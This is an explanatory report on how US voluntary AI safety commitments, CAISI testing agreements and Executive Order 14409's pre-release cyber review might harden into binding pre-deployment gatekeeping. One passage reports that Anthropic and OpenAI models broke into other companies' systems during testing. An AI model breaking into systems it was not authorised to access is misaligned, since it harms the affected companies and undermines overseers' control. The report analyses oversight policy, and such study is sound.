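# Whether Voluntary AI Safety Standards Become Binding Pre-Deployment Gatekeeping in the United States

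## What a pre-deployment gate is and how voluntary testing began

A pre-deployment gate for artificial intelligence is a review that a new AI model must pass before its developer can release it. The United States has such gates for aircraft and medicines, but as of December 2026, no US law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. Current safeguards began as voluntary practices. Companies publish safety policies, test their own models and, by agreement, let government scientists test some of them early. It is unclear whether these practices will become mandatory, but the question is pressing because the government has already forced two models off the market.

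The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, so nobody can list all its dangers from its design alone. Developers look for these dangers with capability evaluations, in which testers give the model hard tasks in a dangerous field, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Testers try to get the model's best performance, because otherwise the test would understate the risk. In a related method, red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses.

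A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), these documents deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They also report that several developers voluntarily added safeguards to new models that year, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

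A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a limited group of organisations (its trusted partners) and later, if at all, to everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company limited access because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

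### Five questions about any gate

Reviews differ so much that the word "gate" is not very useful without a way to compare them. Five questions cover most of the differences.

1. What triggers review? It might be the computing power that went into training, a dangerous ability that turns up in tests, or simply the developer's decision to launch.
2. What evidence does the reviewer get? A developer's own summary is a good deal weaker than direct access to the model.
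3. Who decides: the developer, an outside evaluator or an official?
4. Can release go ahead without approval? This includes the case where the reviewer runs out of time or never replies.
5. What happens to a company that skips the review? Possible answers run from nothing, through lost customers, to a fine or a ban.

A legal gate is a rule that forbids release until an official body permits it or a set waiting period ends. Whether one exists depends on the answer to the fourth question, which anyone can find by reading the law.

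A practical gate is a review that no law requires but that a company cannot skip without consequences it is unwilling to accept. Suppose every large bank refused to buy a model that government scientists had not tested. Releasing an untested model would remain lawful, but a developer that depended on banks for revenue would still submit its models. Identifying a practical gate therefore depends on the fifth question, which is much harder to answer here because a company that submits its models for the feedback behaves the same way as one that is afraid to refuse. The difference becomes visible only when a company refuses, so it is important to look at what happened to companies that declined or were slow to sign.

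### From disclosure to licence

Governments and industries can ask more or less of a developer. AI has plenty of examples of the milder demands. For the severe ones, medicines and aircraft offer longer experience, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models, borrows from both. From weakest to strongest, the steps are these:

- Publishing a safety framework. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced one by November 2025.
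- Giving test access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute examine their major new models.
- A waiting period. Under a 1938 law the Food and Drug Administration had 60 days in which to refuse a new medicine.
- A stop power, meaning authority to block a release or order a withdrawal. The same 1938 law let the agency seize products.
- A licence. A manufacturer cannot market a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it.

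A waiting period is the weakest form of legal gate. Under anything weaker, the developer chooses its own launch date, however much it discloses and however many outsiders test the model. A waiting period lets the developer launch if the regulator does not act in time, as drug makers could when the regulator let its 60 days run out. A licence requires the regulator's approval, and an aircraft maker cannot sell without it.

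The stop power is a little hard to place in this order. Release goes ahead unless an official acts, so the power alone is not a legal gate. But a company that fears an order to withdraw its product a week after launch has a strong reason to ask officials first. Occasional use of the stop power could therefore create a gate in practice, without any new rule about release.

*Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator authorise a training run before it starts, agree with the developer on a list of requirements and the experiments to meet them, and permit release only once the results are in. Oversight would start this early because thieves can steal a model, or its developer can use it internally, before any public release, and a gate at release would not address either risk.

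### The White House commitments of 2023

Voluntary testing became federal policy on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which ranged from labelling AI-generated images to protecting against theft. The first was to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination as areas the tests should cover. The companies also agreed to publish a report on each significant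 new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. But each company would design its own tests and bring in the outside experts itself, and no test result obliged it to hold a model back.

The commitments were also narrower in scope than they appear. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) highlights their explicit focus on frontier models. The text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models that mark that frontier. It is unclear whether the frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves with the industry. If it is fixed, the commitments cover nearly every serious model since. If it moves, they don't require a developer to test a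 new model that is slightly behind the leader, even if that model is dangerous.

A company that declined to sign faced no penalty, and the text assigned no agency to check whether signatories kept their commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Biden administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

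### A compulsory report, and its repeal

A binding requirement followed three months later, but it only obliged companies to report information. *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing what it calls dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the department wrote a technical definition, the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

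Above that line, a company had to report its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its red-team tests. The legal authority for this requirement came from the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to produce guidelines for the tests. Until then, companies were to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

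The order's reporting provisions set a precise trigger and clearly required evidence, but they gave no official the power to hold a model back. A company could have filed alarming results and launched the model the same day. The trigger was also set high. *Certified Safe* pointed out in August 2024 that no model yet trained had crossed it, so the duty applied only to companies that were planning or training something bigger.

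Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth among 78 revoked measures and gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or revise it where necessary. The only compulsory part of the federal approach had lasted less than fifteen months. Any president can revoke a duty created by executive order, which is a reason to look to Congress for a more durable one.

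### Testing agreements and the change to CAISI

Voluntary testing continued after the order that led to it ended. After the 2023 order was issued, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests for advanced models. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

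The memoranda gave the government better evidence than the 2023 commitments had, because its scientists could now examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Developers still decided whether to release their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have withheld a model from testing or ignored the government's advice without breaking the law.

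Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute, which might easily have been scrapped like the order, and announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the centre's duties included making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The statement omits bias and discrimination, which the 2023 commitments had listed alongside weapons. The narrower remit probably helped the testing to survive, since an administration that disliked AI regulation could still want to know how a model might help a hacker.

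On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with developers to fit its new instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could measure everything a model was able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies could take part. The announcement gives no length for the review window, the period before release in which outside reviewers have access.

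Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these evaluations mattered, because the count of 40 does not separate tests before release from tests after it, and NIST did not say whether any of them had delayed or changed a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

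Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the Commerce Department had taken its announcement of the new agreements offline. The link later led to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The agreements seem to have been unaffected, since Quartz (2026) still counted all three companies among those with a deal the following month.

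At the end of May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements with CAISI, but Meta, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, did not. No law stopped Meta from releasing a model that CAISI had never seen, and CAISI's announcement mentioned no consequence for staying out. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a practical gate at that date, because not having signed is different from refusing, and no large developer had publicly refused.

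## How federal pre-release review works

The CAISI agreements give one part of the government early access to new models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route. The order puts security agencies in charge and covers only one danger, a model's ability to break into computer systems. It is the closest federal measure to a general system of pre-release review.

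The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also directs agencies to strengthen their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws. Only section 3, which is a few hundred words long, covers the review of new models.

### Section 3, step by step

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard test of how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop it. The NSA is a military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a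 model to do well or badly on its tasks, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

The next step is designation. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the military. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is consulted on the system's design, but the order does not list it among those the NSA Director must consult on designation. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may not know in advance whether a model exceeds the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Developers can ask while the model is still in development, and are expected to under the order. Designation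 by itself does not oblige a developer to do anything.

A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the date on which developers plan to release the model "to other trusted partners", but many reports wrongly count them back from the public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, makes this mistake and also treats the 30 days as a deadline for handing a model over, rather than the maximum length of the government's access.

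Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partner release and two months before the public launch. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public launch. It also sets no minimum for government access before the partner release, so a single day would fit the text. It doesn't explain how to count the 30 days if a developer releases straight to the public.

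The missing limit is a practical concern. On 26 June, before the details of the new system existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. The order's 30-day limit does not apply to the delay between release to partners and release to the public.

In the last step, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access to the model. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power grid operator, for example, could use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers can use the same model to exploit them. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements, such as when officials object to a company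 on the developer's list.

### What the disclaimer does

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is the main reason to call the system voluntary, and it means that no official can cite section 3 as authority for blocking a release.

Section 3(c) of the order states only that one section does not create a licensing power; it does not ban licensing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the text in describing it as explicitly forbidding an approval system. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Section 3(c) did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export-control law to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the signing.

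The president may not have given up much by including the disclaimer in section 3(c). Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The order invokes no such statute. On that view, section 3(c) mostly describes the existing limits of presidential power, and a future president would need Congress to create a licensing system even if the clause were not there.

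### The draft that Trump pulled

The order was nearly signed in a stronger form. Before the first draft appeared in May, some administration officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a medicine before its maker can sell it. The draft was much milder. It already described the review as voluntary and included the disclaimer. The main difference from the signed order was that the draft allowed longer government access, up to 90 days.

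That was too long for parts of the industry. A 21 May report that drew on CNN, *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), said the timeline was still under discussion and some companies were pushing for 14 days. Trump called off the signing after the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for it. According to Lennett, the cancellation followed an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

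The version he signed less than two weeks later was nearly identical, except that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. This helped developers that release new models every few months, since a three-month review could take up much of a model's time at the frontier. But testers lost time they could have used to repeat tests and check whether a developer's fixes worked.

The episode also suggests that companies had more leverage than the government in May and could still refuse review. A few telephone calls were enough to stop a voluntary scheme on the day it was due to be signed. Commerce's action against Anthropic in June changed the balance of power.

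### A framework that only participants can read

Section 3 left most of the working rules to a separate voluntary framework, due by 1 August. The framework was supposed to set out how the government would protect developers' secrets while accessing their models, and which trusted partners would get early access. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

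The timing was awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government's benchmark was meant to measure those same abilities. The White House official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

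On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies in Washington. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with several smaller firms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the White House did not intend to publish the document and that only companies in the process would see its details. The participants also discussed open-source models. Review before release is especially important for these models because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

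The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Meta is included although it had no agreement with CAISI in May. Musk's company xAI did have an agreement but is not listed, which is weak evidence that it refused, because the list may be incomplete. Even the listed companies may not have agreed to hand over a model, which is a much bigger commitment than going to a meeting or reading the rules.

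More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right objected to the secrecy and asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result. Nolan (2026) reported a commercial worry that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Being chosen as a trusted partner is commercially valuable because a company that receives a powerful model weeks before its competitors can use it to improve its own products.

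The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It sought the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the system, according to its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

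On 30 October, the government produced an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The index confirms that a short written framework existed by the deadline, a question Forlini had left open in August.

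The government gave three legal grounds for withholding the framework: it contained classified information, another statute protected it, and it was privileged, a category that includes internal deliberations. The first ground is a little surprising. When Axios asked about publication in August, the official answered that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggested that at least some of the framework was unclassified.

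CAISI may also be publishing fewer test results. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the reports are right, the public may lose access to both the rules of federal testing and its results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, that could revise all these arrangements. He named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official.

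The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and what the group calls "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will also run a working group on an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September.

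The task force's most concrete project is a reporting system, which Michael is to build. Developers would use it to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but reporting an incident after it happens is a different duty from submitting a model before release. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

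By early December 2026 the framework was still private and the task force had not replaced it, but the task force's wider remit could still matter. The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that posed no hacking risk but was very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but those are also voluntary. A study that treats biosecurity as a separate area could give officials a reason to extend the new review to biological risks.

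### What kind of gate this is

The five questions that distinguish one gate from another have fairly clear answers for the order, though less clear ones for the framework.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A developer's decision to take part, and a cyber score above a classified threshold |
| What evidence does the reviewer get? | Access to the model, though the order does not specify what kind |
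| Who decides? | The NSA Director decides whether a model is covered, and the developer decides whether to release it |
| Can release go ahead without approval? | Yes |
| What happens to a company that skips review? | Nothing under the order, though officials may use other powers |

The fourth answer means that the order creates no legal gate. It does not create a waiting period either, because a developer can decline to provide access or launch before the 30 days are over. The unpublished framework might add a constraint, such as an agreement in which a participating company promises to wait for the results. Such an agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and nobody outside the process knows whether any company has.

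Developers can't enforce the 30-day limit. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review dragged on for 45 days could not use the order to make officials finish. Its only option would be to launch before the review ended. The limit therefore hardly matters to a company that feels free to do that, and a company that is afraid to do so can't rely on it.

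### Could it harden into an expected standard?

Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become de facto standards of care. A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company when someone sues over an injury. If every other large developer gave its models to the NSA for testing, one that did not might look careless after an accident. The firm adds that companies that don't participate may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations, especially as their peers join.

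Section 3(c) is a weak answer to this argument because a custom can develop without anyone's authorisation. A customer can insist on a federal review that no official has the power to require, and a court can ask why a company skipped it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, at least to pressure from customers and courts. A bank cannot easily ask its AI supplier to prove that a model passed a test when the criteria are classified and the framework is private. A judge would have trouble comparing a company's conduct with rules that neither side can produce. Officials, however, know the rules and can change what they expect of companies without telling anyone else. So as long as the framework stays private, review is more likely to become binding through government pressure than through the market.

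*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that voluntary standards have already become binding in practice. It calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and relies mainly on the sequence of events in June and July. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

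This is good evidence that a government request changed a launch, because Altman had wanted open access from the first day. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist yet. OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor, and that threat would have put pressure on OpenAI with or without Executive Order 14409. The order may have contributed a regular channel for officials to make such requests. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing claim.

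Others argue that the system is too weak to become a standard of any kind. Senator Bernie Sanders called the order voluntary and said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said in July that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models might be so narrow that few models meet them, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, relies on existing funds, and does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work.

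Of these gaps, refusal by a major developer would do the most to stop the review from becoming an expected standard, since such a standard depends on most of the industry following it. A narrow threshold would limit the standard to a handful of models, but those would be the ones officials care about most. A short or badly funded review could still become universal practice, but it would be a poor safeguard, and companies might prefer a weak review.

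Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the pressure to grow. He argues that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control AI development, including decisions about content that have little to do with security. He and Sanders disagree less than it seems, because Sanders is describing what the order requires today, which is very little, while Thierer is worried about what officials could do with it later.

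### Two proposals for a stronger review

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes that would keep the system voluntary. Both respond to the concentration of decisions in a few agencies. The NSA Director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake.

Under the first proposal, the Defense Department would choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers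 whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use after an outside assessment.

This would probably improve the testing. But the centres are less independent of the government than of the developers, because many of them work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. They might well catch a badly designed test but hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold was wrong. An extra assessor would also need time, and the government has access for at most 30 days.

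Under the second proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A company that runs a water system could then find out whether it qualified for early access, and a company that officials had turned away could compare its case with the published standard. This seems the easier change, since the government can describe who may receive a model early without revealing how it tests one. It would also make favouritism harder to hide. A developer still would not know whether its own model was covered, because the federation's plan leaves the benchmark classified.

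## Why companies follow standards they could refuse

Submitting a model for voluntary review takes staff time and sometimes delays the launch. Developers have some reason to accept this, because a test can find a flaw before customers do, but they sometimes accept more work and delay than that benefit would justify. Economists who studied pollution faced the same puzzle decades ago, and their explanations lead to quite different forecasts for AI.

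### The threat of a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli described a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. The regulator offers a voluntary standard. If the firm accepts, the regulator gives up on legislation. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The firm is weighing a certain cost against a possible one, so it accepts when:

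cost of the voluntary standard ≤ p × cost of the law

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing law would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary standard that costs up to $20 million. If a model then causes a serious accident and the chance rises to 60%, the developer will accept a standard that costs up to $60 million, even though the proposed law hasn't changed.

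The regulator also has to prefer the bargain, and it may well do so because a firm that can choose its own methods often gets the same result for less money. A developer might spend $60 million to reach a level of safety that would cost $100 million under a detailed statute. But if the threat of legislation is weak, the firm has no reason to offer much. Segerson and Miceli found that a voluntary agreement could leave the environment better or worse off than legislation, depending partly on how strong the threat was and which side had more bargaining power.

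If this account is right, AI companies will cooperate more when they are more afraid of being compelled. OpenAI's reluctant acceptance of a limited launch in June 2026, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, fits this prediction well. OpenAI was probably more worried about an agency than about Congress, but the incentive to cooperate is the same.

January 2025 is a harder case. Trump repealed the federal reporting duty, which presumably made a new law look less likely, yet Anthropic and OpenAI kept their testing agreements. Perhaps testing cost so little that even a small threat justified it, or perhaps the companies valued the results. Outsiders can observe neither p nor the cost, so they can easily fit the formula to almost any event afterwards.

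A threat of legislation can also be weaker when several companies face it together. If four developers accept the $60 million standard and Congress then loses interest, a fifth that refused escapes both the standard and the law, so each developer has a reason to hold out while the others comply. A threat against one named company does not have this weakness, which may be why Commerce's action affected a competitor so quickly.

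### Acting early to prevent a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett changed the order of events so that firms move first. In their account, people who would benefit from a law must organise to get it, which is expensive, so they will only do so if the law would be a big enough improvement on what firms already do. Firms can therefore restrain themselves just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile.

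In another invented example, a law would be worth $50 million to the public, and a campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. If firms do nothing, the public gains $20 million by campaigning, so it campaigns. If firms adopt a voluntary standard worth $25 million to the public, the law would add only another $25 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign and no law passes. The public gains $25 million instead of $20 million, but it gets half the protection the law would have given it.

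Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in the American states. Firms cut their releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, where a campaign would have been easiest to start. This is good evidence that firms respond to political threats, but weaker evidence that their restraint prevented any laws, and Segerson and Miceli's account would predict the same pattern.

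If AI companies follow voluntary standards to forestall regulation, a scheme that works well would make binding pre-deployment requirements less likely, because it would satisfy the people who might otherwise demand them. Companies would also make pledges when public anger is rising, and promise just enough to calm it.

Forestalling regulation gets harder once the public has organised. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a national poll from mid-September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Companies would need to offer much more to satisfy that public than to satisfy one that had barely heard of the problem.

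### Asking for a law that binds competitors

Neither account explains why a company would ask for regulation, but by July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role.

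One explanation is that these companies already pay much of the cost of complying. Suppose a careful developer spends $60 million on testing and a competitor spends nothing. A law that requires the testing might cost the careful developer an extra $5 million in paperwork and the competitor $65 million in testing and paperwork. The careful developer should support the law if it expects to gain more than $5 million in profit when its competitor launches later or charges more.

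A more sympathetic explanation is that companies want to be careful, but competition makes it hard to do so alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged in a signed statement "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. A rule that bound every developer would relieve that pressure.

If either version is right, companies with expensive safety programmes will lobby for a binding pre-deployment requirement, and will lobby harder as competitors with cheaper programmes catch up. They would also want the requirement to cover every competitor, which a voluntary scheme can't do. This is the only one of the three explanations in which following voluntary standards leads companies themselves to seek binding ones.

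A company that cares about safety and one that wants to weaken its competitors would ask for much the same statute. Officials have tended to assume the worse motive. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair, publicly doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. The details of a proposal may reveal more about a company's motive than the request itself. A company mainly interested in safety should accept rules that burden its own business, while a company seeking an advantage would prefer requirements it already meets.

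### How well companies kept earlier promises

The best-known test of an industry pledge comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Later that decade the industry's American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that did not comply.

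In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members. They used the releases that about 3,600 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly. The whole industry became cleaner over the decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success.

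Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture. For example, their pollution may have been harder to cut. Still, the result is what one would expect if some companies joined for the reputation and left the expensive work to others. AI has only a handful of leading developers, which are easier to watch than 1,500 companies. But King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law required facilities to report their emissions, and no comparable federal record exists for the safety of AI models.

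The evidence on AI itself comes from the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies that had signed by then, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

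The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, so the zeros don't prove that those companies had poor security. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because OpenAI might have done the same things without signing. But companies are under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't check. On this evidence, the companies that signed differed widely in how far they kept the commitments, and those that lagged faced no obvious consequences.

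### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most recent American pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one.

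The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. The company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
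2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

None of the four points requires a company to get approval before a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's own board, which decides what to do. The commitment states no penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said he might set up a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. The Super Intelligence Force later created a working group on the accord,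 which could still give it some structure.

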